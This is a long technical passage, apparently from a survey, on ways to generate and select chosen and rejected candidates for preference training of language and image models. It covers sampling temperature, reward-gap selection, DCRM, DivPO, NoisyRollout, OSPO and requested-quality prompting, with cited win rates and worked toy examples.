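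The result was different for chat, where both answers in a pair came from sampling and a reward model labelled them. Lowering the temperature helped Mistral-7B-Instruct only down to about 1, and Gemma-2-2B only down to about 0.9. Below those temperatures, the two answers became too similar and the trained models got worse.

The best temperature also seems to depend on the number of candidates. When Jin and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt instead of two from the same Mistral model, and used losses that compare more than two answers, they searched temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2 and chose 0.8. Ten draws are likely to include some distinct answers even at a temperature where two draws usually match.

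These experiments suggest that rejected answers should be typical of the model in training. If so, weight noise, like a separately trained network, would be more useful for finding the chosen answer than the rejected one. The study did not test that combination.

### The gap in quality

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more answers per prompt often doesn't give better pairs, even though the best answer improves and the worst gets worse. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst. The trained model's win rate was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

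To find better pairs, they drew 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They then picked seven answers: the worst, the best, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. This gave 21 possible pairings, and they trained each of four models separately on each pairing, producing 84 trained models.

The pairing of μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ was usually the best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it gave 48.2%. They repeated some of the pairings for that model with 400 answers per prompt:

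| Rejected answer | Win rate, best answer chosen | Win rate, answer at μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | |

The untrained model scored 23.8%, so every pairing helped. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, which makes differences of a point or two unreliable, but the drop at each end of the table is much larger. Models trained with the worst answer as the rejected one scored 7 to 11 points lower than those trained with the answer at μ − 2σ.

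Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. They argue that a large gap between the scores of the two answers saturates the DPO loss, and for normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ answers grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Their argument treats the reward model's scores as part of the loss, but the loss contains the trained model's own gains, which start at zero for every pair. Their training curves do show that the loss falls furthest on the best-against-worst pairs, so the model learns to separate them easily.

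A simpler possibility is that the worst of many answers contains a fault the model rarely produces. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain a habitual fault, such as misreading the question, another 1% are badly broken, and the reward model scores the broken ones lowest. The worst of $n$ answers is then broken with probability $1-0.99^n$ and has the habitual fault with probability $0.99^n-0.69^n$. The last column repeats the measured win rates:

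| Answers per prompt | Worst answer is broken | Worst answer has the habitual fault | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 79% | 45.2% |
| 20 | 18% | 82% | 46.9% |
| 60 | 45% | 55% | 43.0% |
| 400 | 98% | 2% | 42.0% |

The two fault rates are invented, so the similar pattern doesn't prove anything. But the example shows how a larger pool can replace a recurring mistake with an occasional one in almost every pair. DPO then trains mostly against an error that the model makes once in a hundred answers.

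Some indirect evidence supports this. If the scores were normally distributed, the worst of 200 answers would on average be only about 0.75σ below the μ − 2σ point. Yet with 200 samples, moving the rejected answer from μ − 2σ to the worst answer lowered the win rate from 48.1% to 43.1%. That drop is large for so small a step, which suggests that the real scores have a long lower tail, perhaps of broken outputs. Reading the rejected answers would settle the question.

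The final recipe from Xiao and colleagues uses the best of all $n$ answers as the chosen answer and the worst of five random ones as the rejected answer. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normal scores it averages only μ − 1.16σ. The difference matters little, since rejecting answers at μ − σ worked almost as well. With this recipe, win rates generally rose as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, with diminishing returns. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 75.2% and 77.3% regardless of the number of samples, so the extra samples mainly improved chat.

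The gains are also modest for the amount of sampling. Pairing the best of 400 answers per prompt with the one at μ − 2σ gave 49.1%, while an earlier paper had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five answers. Xiao and colleagues got only 45.2% when they ran the five-answer version themselves.

Jin and colleagues enlarged the pool differently, by keeping answers from earlier rounds of training. For Gemma-2-2B, this raised the raw win rate from 66.6% to 72.5%, but the length-adjusted rate only from 55.1% to 56.0%, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. The comparison also shares a weakness with the old-checkpoint experiments. Adding old answers made the pool both larger and older, so the effects of size and age can't be separated.

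### When difficult examples help and when they harm

The finding that "harder is better" on GSM8K is compatible with the poor results for answers of similar quality, because the two involve different kinds of difficulty. A wrong solution sampled at temperature 0.7 is hard because it is plausible to the model, but it is still definitely wrong. When the best answer is paired with one at μ + 2σ, the difficulty is that there may be no real difference in quality.

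Label errors make the second kind worse. Suppose the reward model's score for each answer has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ/2. The model then misranks two answers about 8% of the time if they truly differ by σ, and about 24% of the time if they differ by σ/2. A program that checks final answers doesn't misrank plausible mistakes in this way, so difficult pairs are safer in maths than in chat.

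### How much the two texts differ

A pair can have a clear difference in quality and still teach the wrong lesson if the answers also differ in style, length and wording. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that divides the useful difference by the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward, and $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. The last term, $p_\Delta$, is the absolute difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

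In an invented example, one pair has a reward difference of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 39, so its DCRM is 0.0100/440, or 0.000023. A second pair has a smaller reward difference of 0.03, but its distances are only 200 and 19, so its DCRM is higher, at 0.0075/220, or 0.000034. When reward differences are this small, $\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5$ is almost exactly $r_\Delta/4$, so DCRM is roughly proportional to reward difference per unit of distance.

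Huang and Goyal then trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs from different sources. Its win rate before training was 12.6%. DCRM is in scaled units:

| Who wrote the answers | How they formed the pair | Average edit distance | Average reward difference | DCRM | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 itself | Best and worst of five | 427 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Best and worst of five | 370 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
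| Mistral-7B | Best and worst of five | 526 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Gemma and Mistral | One answer each, labelled by the reward model | 542 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Largest reward difference among five answers each | 495 | 0.038 | 2.21 | 16.2% |
| Gemma and Mistral | One answer each, Gemma's always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

Huang and Goyal conclude that pairs from one source work better than pairs from two. But their main comparison favors the single-source pairs, which are the best and worst of five answers, while the mixed pairs use one answer from each model. With five answers from each model, the mixed pairs did slightly better than pairs from Gemma or Mistral alone. In the same test on two other trained models, the mixed pairs scored between the two single-source sets.

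The table shows more clearly that LLaMA-2 learned most from its own answers. Gemma-2B did too, which fits the theory that a pair should contain the trained model's own errors. But LLaMA-3.2-1B had a win rate of 22.8% after training on its own answers and 27.8% after training on those of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A model that small may benefit more from higher-quality chosen answers than from pairs that contain its own errors.

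Always choosing Gemma's answer gave the worst results. It also gave direct evidence of the shortcut described earlier, in which a model learns who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. The reward model preferred Mistral's answer in about 30% of cases, so many labels were doubtful. After training, LLaMA-2 used more emojis, bold text and bullet points, as Gemma did. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were parts of emojis. In a related test on GSM8K, people wrote the chosen solutions and LLaMA-2 wrote the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to repeat nonsensical calculations, apparently because the human solutions contained more digits.

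Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Choosing pairs by DCRM instead of by reward difference raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% using pairs of its own answers, but made no difference for LLaMA-2. Choosing pairs only for their small distance gave LLaMA-2 a win rate of just 14.8%, because such pairs lack the useful differences as well as the useless ones.

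### Near-identical pairs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, tested an extreme case in which each rejected answer was a copy of the preferred answer with two tokens swapped at random. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these pairs won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

They also added the damaged copy to the existing set of alternatives and picked the rejected answer at random. The win rate was 23.6%, compared with 33.7% without the copies. If each copy joined five ordinary alternatives, only about one pair in six contained nearly identical answers, yet the win rate fell by about ten points.

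DPO can make the chosen answer less likely because its loss depends on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −45 and the rejected one's from −41 to −60. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.220, even though the chosen answer has become about 150 times less likely.

The tokens after the first difference explain why similar texts invite this. Take one such token that appears in both answers, with probability $p_w$ after the chosen text and $p_l$ after the rejected text. DPO pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p_w$ in the first context and down in proportion to $1-p_l$ in the second. If the contexts are so similar that the network can barely treat them separately, the two pushes combine:

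$$(1-p_w)-(1-p_l) = p_l-p_w$$

A model is usually less sure of what comes next after scrambled text, so $p_l$ is smaller than $p_w$ and the net push, $p_l - p_w$, is negative. If the token has a probability of 0.95 after the correct text and 0.80 after the scrambled text, the net push is −0.15. Training then makes the token less likely in both places, and the same can happen at hundreds of later positions.

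Small edit distances are not always harmful, though. In PORT, the experiment with school maths problems, pairs that differed only in their digits worked best. Each text was a single step, so few tokens followed the changed digits, and the digits determined whether the step was right. Randomly swapped tokens in a long chat answer have neither advantage. The swapping experiment also took its alternatives from several language models, so it doesn't measure how often one model's own samples are similar enough to do harm.

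### Repeated mistakes and occasional ones

Picking a wrong answer at random already favours recurring mistakes. If 13 of 20 attempts at a problem are wrong, with 12 giving the answer 14 for the same bad reason and one giving 37 because of a slip, a random choice picks the recurring mistake as the rejected answer 12 times out of 13. Removing duplicate answers first would reduce that to half the time.

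Jin and colleagues used this kind of random choice in a separate experiment with Mistral-7B. After supervised training, the model wrote 20 solutions per problem, and they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. DPO then raised accuracy under greedy decoding from 76.8% to 79.9% on GSM8K and from 23.3% to 25.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. The share of problems solved within 100 attempts also rose, from 97.4% to 98.3% on GSM8K and from 67.8% to 68.5% on MATH. They didn't test whether recurring mistakes were responsible.

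When choosing a rejected answer, it is easy to confuse how badly an answer scores with how often the model makes that mistake. A reward model may give the lowest score to a strange, rare failure, while a mistake users see every day scores only somewhat below average. In maths, counting identical final answers shows how often each wrong answer occurs. In chat, someone would have to group answers by their faults, which is much harder.

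Chen and colleagues propose MC-PO, which picks the rejected answer from a set of alternatives with probability proportional to $e^{\beta g(y)}$, where $g(y)$ is the gain in log-probability since training began, rather than targeting the worst or most common answer. At the start every gain is zero, so all the alternatives are equally likely to be picked. Later, with β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 5 is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected as one whose log-probability has fallen by 5. MC-PO therefore concentrates on bad answers that training is accidentally making more likely.

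In the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where one model wrote all the candidates, MC-PO raised the win rate from 64.2% to 66.9%. It also lost less than random selection when the damaged copies were present, scoring 29.0% against 23.6%. Chen and colleagues say this is because MC-PO avoids superficially similar answers. That is puzzling, because a near-copy shares most of its tokens with the chosen answer. The near-copy's gain should therefore usually rise too, which would make MC-PO more likely to pick it.

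### Diversity as a selection rule

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, select pairs by both quality and rarity. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of answers from one model and score them.
2. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A threshold ρ sets the size of each group as a share of the range.
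3. Choose the rarest answer in the top group and reject the most common one in the bottom group.

If scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, the top group contains answers scoring at least 0.17 and the bottom group those scoring at most 0.13. With ρ = 0, the method is ordinary best-against-worst selection. An answer counts as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if its words seldom appear in the other answers, or if another language model judges it unusual.

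Lanchantin and colleagues reject answers that are both poor and common because preference training tends to make a model repeat itself. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person, it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Their method also fits the aim of correcting recurring mistakes, although they did not design it for that.

They measured diversity as the number of different names, cities and occupations, each divided by the number of valid outputs, and averaged the three:

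| Training | Diversity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO on fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

DPO on fresh samples produced the least diverse outputs, probably because each round of training made the next round's samples less varied. The same loss of diversity could also hurt GRPO, which needs responses with different rewards in each group. DivPO increased diversity entirely through its choice of pairs, using ordinary output sampling at a temperature of 1.

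However, in most of these pairs both answers were valid and had the same reward, so there was no error to correct. The selection rule also counted word frequencies, which is close to what the test measured. In a second, more informative task, the model had to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title, and a reward model judged the list. With ρ = 30%, DivPO's answers were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower.

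The gain shrank when the untrained model expanded these lists into full paragraphs. Stories based on DivPO's lists used 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, but only 6% more than those based on the untrained model's. None of these tasks has right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether DivPO removes common mistakes in reasoning.

### A random plan and a careful text

Output sampling can produce a persistent change if the randomness enters early enough. In *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes a short plan, such as a few keywords or a one-line summary, at a higher temperature. It then writes the answer at a lower temperature, with the plan in its context.

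The plan acts as a persistent perturbation because the program samples it once and every later token depends on it. Two candidates with different plans differ in a consistent direction throughout, as candidates from two perturbed models might, even though they come from the same weights. The low temperature in the second stage makes random changes less likely in ordinary tokens that don't need to vary.

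In the earlier example of a proof by contradiction, sampling completed all five unusual steps about once in 77 attempts. If sampling only the plan at a higher temperature doubles the chance of the first step and leaves the other steps unchanged, the model succeeds about once in 39 attempts. Suppose the trainer instead raises the temperature everywhere, which still doubles the chance of the first step but adds a 0.2% risk of a ruinous token at each of 500 positions. Only 37% of answers avoid such a token, and the success rate falls to about one in 105, lower than the original one in 77.

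Weight noise might produce some changes that a plan can't. A plan can lead a model to use another method, but it probably won't stop the model from dropping minus signs whenever it expands brackets, because that error doesn't depend on the plan. The model also has to generate the plan and then follow it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 182 programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote its plans as comments between the lines of code:

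| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 18.7% | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| Plan first | 16.5% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

With ten attempts, the lead is seven problems. More variety helped over many attempts but lowered accuracy on the first, as weight noise did in some of the experiments by Bai and colleagues. The best temperatures were 0.73 for the comments and 0.60 for the code, which are closer together than the idea suggests. The best for ordinary sampling was 0.52. In a test of a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems, one temperature for both stages worked just as well, so the benefit there came from writing the plan rather than from making it more random.

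They also used the method to generate training data, though not preference pairs. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters attempted maths problems and trained on their own correct solutions. Models that planned first were more accurate at every size, and the advantage was largest for the 14-billion-parameter model. But these models also planned during the test, which by itself makes them work in smaller steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied training candidates from the effect of planning. Their DPO experiment doesn't separate them either, because it used pairs from an existing dataset, with plans added by another model.

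## Candidates made by changing the input

Developers can produce contrasting candidates by changing the model's input while keeping the weights and sampling method the same. *Undirected* changes, such as rewording the question, vary the answers, but a judge or checker still has to rank them. *Directed* changes, such as asking for a bad answer, are meant to introduce a known fault, so developers know in advance which candidate to reject.

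Either way, the trainer usually pairs the answers with the original prompt. The model then trains on text it generated from a different input, which creates the same kind of mismatch as weight noise.

### Rewording the prompt

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, tested several undirected changes. Some came from a fixed list for the whole task, such as a role for the model to play ("mentor", "innovator") or a general strategy for solving problems. For others, a model suggested ideas for solving the specific question or rewrote it, for instance by translating it into Chinese and back.

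With GPT-4o-mini, adding strategies raised the share of MBPP programming problems solved within 100 attempts from 82.1% to 89.9%. Adding roles raised it only to 82.6%, and adding nonsense verse lowered it slightly, to 81.6%. The verse also left the solutions about as similar to each other as before. On HumanEval, another programming test, ideas from a pool of four models raised the share from 90.9% to 95.1%, though other models' ideas add knowledge as well as variety. The gain on MMLU-Pro was larger, from 78.5% to 87.0%, but that test is multiple-choice, so any method that spreads 100 guesses across the options will often hit the right one.

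Their theory of when such changes help resembles the earlier argument for mixing perturbations within a group. Suppose one wording of a problem fails 90% of the time and another fails 50%. If a developer picks one wording at random and makes ten attempts with it, all ten fail 17% of the time on average. With five attempts at each wording, all ten fail 1.8% of the time.

The theorem requires that the wordings differ in how often they succeed on a given problem, and that none do much worse than the original across all problems. The second condition is needed because mixing can also hurt. If the better wording in the example were the original, ten attempts with it alone would all fail only 0.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues found the expected pattern when they varied how closely the added ideas related to the question. Baking tips and word-for-word repetition of the question didn't help,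 while ideas about how to solve the problem helped most.

The benefit can vanish under majority voting. A vote over many attempts gives the right answer only if that answer is the most common one, whereas a checker needs only one correct attempt to choose from. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and the most common wrong answer 30%. If varied prompts change these to 30% and 35%, a large vote switches to the wrong answer, even though 30% of attempts are still right. On the MATH benchmark, the varied prompts gave no consistent gain under voting.

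These experiments covered answering, not training. The voting result matters little for GRPO with an answer checker, but it matters more for methods like TTRL, which reward agreement with the majority, because varied prompts could make them reward a wrong answer.

### Noise in the image

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest training experiment with undirected changes to the input. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on 2,100 geometry problems. For each problem, the model wrote six answers from the clean diagram and six from a copy with random noise added. GRPO then compared all 12 as one group and updated the model as if it had written every answer from the clean diagram, with no importance ratio in the loss to correct for the noisy one.

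These are average scores over six benchmarks, with 12 answers per problem during training:

| Answers in each group | Average score |
|---|---|
| 12 from the clean image, temperature 1.0 | 56.2 |
| 12 from the clean image, temperature 1.2 | 56.7 |
| 12 from the clean image, half at 1.0 and half at 1.2 | 55.7 |
| 6 clean and 6 noisy, temperature 1.0 | 58.5 |
| 12 noisy, temperature 1.0 | 57.8 |

No single temperature from 0.8 to 1.4 did better than 56.7. Mixing temperatures didn't help either, although it had in the experiments by Zhuang and colleagues. On the five benchmarks outside the training problems, GRPO averaged 57.3 with 20 clean answers per problem and 58.3 with only four clean and four noisy ones. Liu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with four orderings of the data, and the groups that mixed clean and noisy answers scored higher each time, by 1.2 to 2.0 points. These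 repeated runs are firmer evidence than most of the weight-noise experiments offer. The gain was smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, at about 0.8 points.

They suggest that comparing clean and noisy answers exposes mistakes in reading the diagram. That can't be the whole explanation, because groups with only noisy answers kept about two-thirds of the gain. Noise probably also makes easy problems useful again. Suppose the model solves a problem 90% of the time from the clean diagram and 50% of the time from the noisy one. Twelve clean attempts all succeed 28% of the time, which leaves nothing to learn from. Six clean and six noisy attempts all succeed less than 1% of the time. Noise in the image would do little for problems that the model nearly always fails, the ones weight noise is supposed to help with.

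The amount of noise has to be right, as with C3PO. Performance improved as the initial noise rose to 500 steps on the paper's scale. At 550 steps, accuracy on the geometry test fell to 39.6%, below plain GRPO's 51.4%, and at 600 training broke down. Even at the best setting, geometry accuracy was only 43.9% if the noise didn't fade during training, compared with 54.9% if it did. Cropping or rotating the diagrams also made training unstable because it often removed information needed for the answer.

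Two variants failed. Pairing each noisy answer with the noisy diagram it came from gave no meaningful gain over GRPO, so the benefit seems to depend on training the model on the clean diagram with answers it wrote from the noisy one. Adding a small penalty to every noisy answer made training diverge because the model learned to tell noisy answers from clean ones, much like the source-recognition shortcut in preference pairs.

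### Faults made to order

With directed changes, a developer doesn't have to wait for the model to make a mistake. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for models that draw images from text. It first examined 16,000 pairs made in the usual way, where Janus-Pro-7B drew several images for each prompt and the best and worst formed the pair. It calls a pair *ambiguous* if both images pass and fail exactly the same questions about the prompt, such as "Is the cat purple?" Such pairs were common in every category of prompt. In the worst cases, both images were entirely right or entirely wrong, so labeling one as better was arbitrary.

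OSPO causes the fault instead:

1. The model writes a prompt, such as "a blue house and a purple cat".
2. It alters the prompt by replacing details ("a green house and a yellow cat"), swapping them ("a purple house and a blue cat") or dropping something ("a blue house"). By default it makes three altered versions.
3. It adds matching background detail to the original and each altered prompt, then draws an image from each.
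4. It answers yes-or-no questions about how well each image fits the original prompt. It discards a pair if the intended good image scores too low or the intended bad one passes every question.
5. It trains on the best remaining pair, using the original short prompt for both images.

Because of the fourth step, the label isn't completely known in advance. The step also excludes pairs in which both images are entirely right or entirely wrong, so OSPO's lower share of ambiguous pairs comes partly from filtering.

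These are results for Janus-Pro-7B. SILMM is the earlier method that picks the best and worst of several images:

| Training | Colour, shape and texture (T2I-CompBench++) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.418 | 0.80 |
| SILMM | 0.584 | 0.80 |
| OSPO | 0.756 | 0.83 |

The large gain is on a benchmark whose prompt formats OSPO copied for training. SILMM used the same formats, so comparing the two is still fair, but the three-point gain on GenEval better indicates how far the improvement generalises. Some of the gain also came from the added background detail. Without it, the score for colour, shape and texture was 0.641. Detailed prompts produce better images, and training on those images with the short prompt teaches the model to produce them without the added detail.

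A rejected image could also be generated from a shuffled prompt, one that belongs to a different image. This is easy, but the result would usually be wrong in every respect. In the GSM8K experiment by Jin and colleagues, replies to unrelated prompts were the least useful rejected answers. Repainting one region of a good image would give a much closer pair, since the rest of the image stays the same. However, the model might learn to spot the seams and smudges left by repainting instead of the fault inside the region. OSPO's swapped details avoid both problems, because the model generates each image from scratch and the prompts differ by only a few words.

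### Asking for a bad answer

For text, the simplest directed change to the input is to say how good the answer should be. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Just Say What You Want* because small models score answers poorly. When Mistral-7B scored its own answers out of 5, it gave about 80% of them a 4. They instead prompted the model for a response worth 10 out of 10, which they used as the chosen answer, and one worth a lower score, which they used as the rejected answer. Requests for higher scores produced better answers, as measured by a separate reward model.

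They trained for three rounds and raised the score requested for the rejected answer each time, starting from 3. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates for Mistral-7B, which scored 21.5% before the first round:

| Source of pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores its own answers | 19.9% | 20.8% | 19.7% |
| Requested scores, rejected answer always 3 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
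| Requested scores, rejected answer rising from 3 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |

*PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of prompting a 34-billion-parameter model, Yi-34B-Chat, for contrasting answers, and checked 200 pairs from each. GPT-4 preferred the answer intended to be better in 75.5% of pairs made with short prefixes such as "helpful, harmless" and their opposites, and in 76.5% of pairs made with good and bad examples. It did so in 91.5% of pairs when the model first wrote down how to craft a good or bad response and then wrote the response. A second judge, PairRM, agreed with the intended label in only 56.5% of the prefix pairs. Labels assigned in advance can therefore be wrong quite often, at least in chat.

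PopAlign combines these three methods with three others, such as pairing a large model with a small one. It raised Yi-6B-Chat's AlpacaEval win rate from 11.8% to 19.0%. Training on prefix pairs alone gave 16.9%, while training on pairs of ordinary samples ranked by Yi-34B-Chat gave 11.7%, no better than the model before this training. But PopAlign makes six pairs per instruction, so part of its lead over the prefix method may come from more data.

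### Errors the model never had

A bad prompt may cause a fault that the model never commits on the real prompt, in which case training removes an error it did not have. Suppose a model that reads "a blue house and a purple cat" draws the right picture 50% of the time, swaps the colours 30% of the time and leaves out the cat 19.9% of the time. Only 0.1% of its pictures show a green house and a yellow cat. Now suppose DPO, with β = 0.1, cuts the fault in the rejected image to a hundredth of its former rate, and the other outcomes grow in proportion:

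| Fault in the rejected image | Rate before | Rate after | Right pictures after | DPO loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours swapped | 30% | 0.3% | 71% | 0.476 |
| Cat missing | 19.9% | 0.2% | 62% | 0.481 |
| Green house, yellow cat | 0.1% | 0.001% | 50% | 0.489 |

The loss starts at 0.693 and falls by almost the same amount for each pair, but the first pair adds 21 points to the share of correct pictures and the last adds almost none. In this example, OSPO's *swap* targets a mistake the model makes, while its *replace* is mostly wasted effort. OSPO's filter doesn't separate the two because it checks only whether the bad image is wrong.

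The last pair can still help through its chosen image, like the pair with the fourth city in the theory section. OSPO's results suggest that the chosen images matter. With the preference loss alone, the GenEval score stayed at 0.79, about where it started, and it rose to 0.83 only when Oh and colleagues added ordinary training on the chosen images. But for colour, shape and texture, the preference loss alone was enough.

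Their choice of loss also reduces the problem. They use SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model. Leaving out the extra weight that OSPO gives to the named objects, its margin is

$$m = \beta(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma$$

where $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected images, given the real prompt. As in DPO, the push is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. With their settings, β = 5 and γ = 2.5, a rejected image that trails the chosen one by 0.1 per token gives a factor of 0.88. If it trails by 1.5, the factor is 0.007. SimPO therefore largely ignores faults that the model already finds very unlikely, whereas DPO starts every pair with the same weight. Replacing SimPO with DPO lowered the score for colour, shape and texture from 0.756 to 0.700, which fits this account, though the DPO run was also shorter.

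There is a theoretical reply to the objection as well. Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what a model writes when someone asks for an answer with score $r$:

$$\pi(y|x,r) \propto p(r|x,y)\,\pi(y|x)$$

The last factor is the model's ordinary probability of writing $y$. If the rule holds, a model asked for a bad answer mostly gives bad answers it was already likely to write. But a model may instead imitate incompetence and make mistakes it would never make otherwise. The rule describes an ideal response to the request, and training does not guarantee that a model follows it.

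The experiments give a partial answer. The best evidence that the rejected answer should be close to the model's normal behaviour is the rising score in the study by Xu and colleagues. Both versions used the same request for the chosen answer, but raising the score of the rejected one added 2.2 points by the third round. The benefits also carry over to ordinary prompts. After one round, the trained model reached 23.4% without any request for quality, while the untrained model reached only 22.5% when its prompt asked for a perfect answer.

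PopAlign pairs seem to help less when the model being trained is unlike the models that helped write them. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on pairs that the Yi models had helped write, its score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of 10, rose from 8.0 to 8.2, compared with a rise from 6.0 to 6.6 for Yi-6B-Chat. They conclude that the model writing the pairs should be close to the one being trained, but LLaMA-3 also had less room to improve.

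Many image generators use a similar contrast outside training, when they produce a picture. At each step they make two predictions, one with the real prompt and one with an empty or negative prompt, and push the picture away from the second. In *Diffusion-NPO*, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on reversed preference pairs, so that it favoured bad images, and used it for the second prediction. This raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average PickScore, a measure of human preference, from 20.75 to 21.26. When the generator had already had preference training, however, the two predictions were often too different to combine well, and the researchers usually had to mix some of the good model's training into the bad one. Here too, the bad example worked best when it stayed close to the model it was correcting.

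Oh and colleagues don't report how often the faults they induce occur with the original prompts. Checking would take little extra work. Janus-Pro could generate ordinary images from those prompts, and the yes-or-no questions that OSPO already generates could be used to identify the faults. A trainer could then keep the altered prompts that reproduce common faults and drop the rest.
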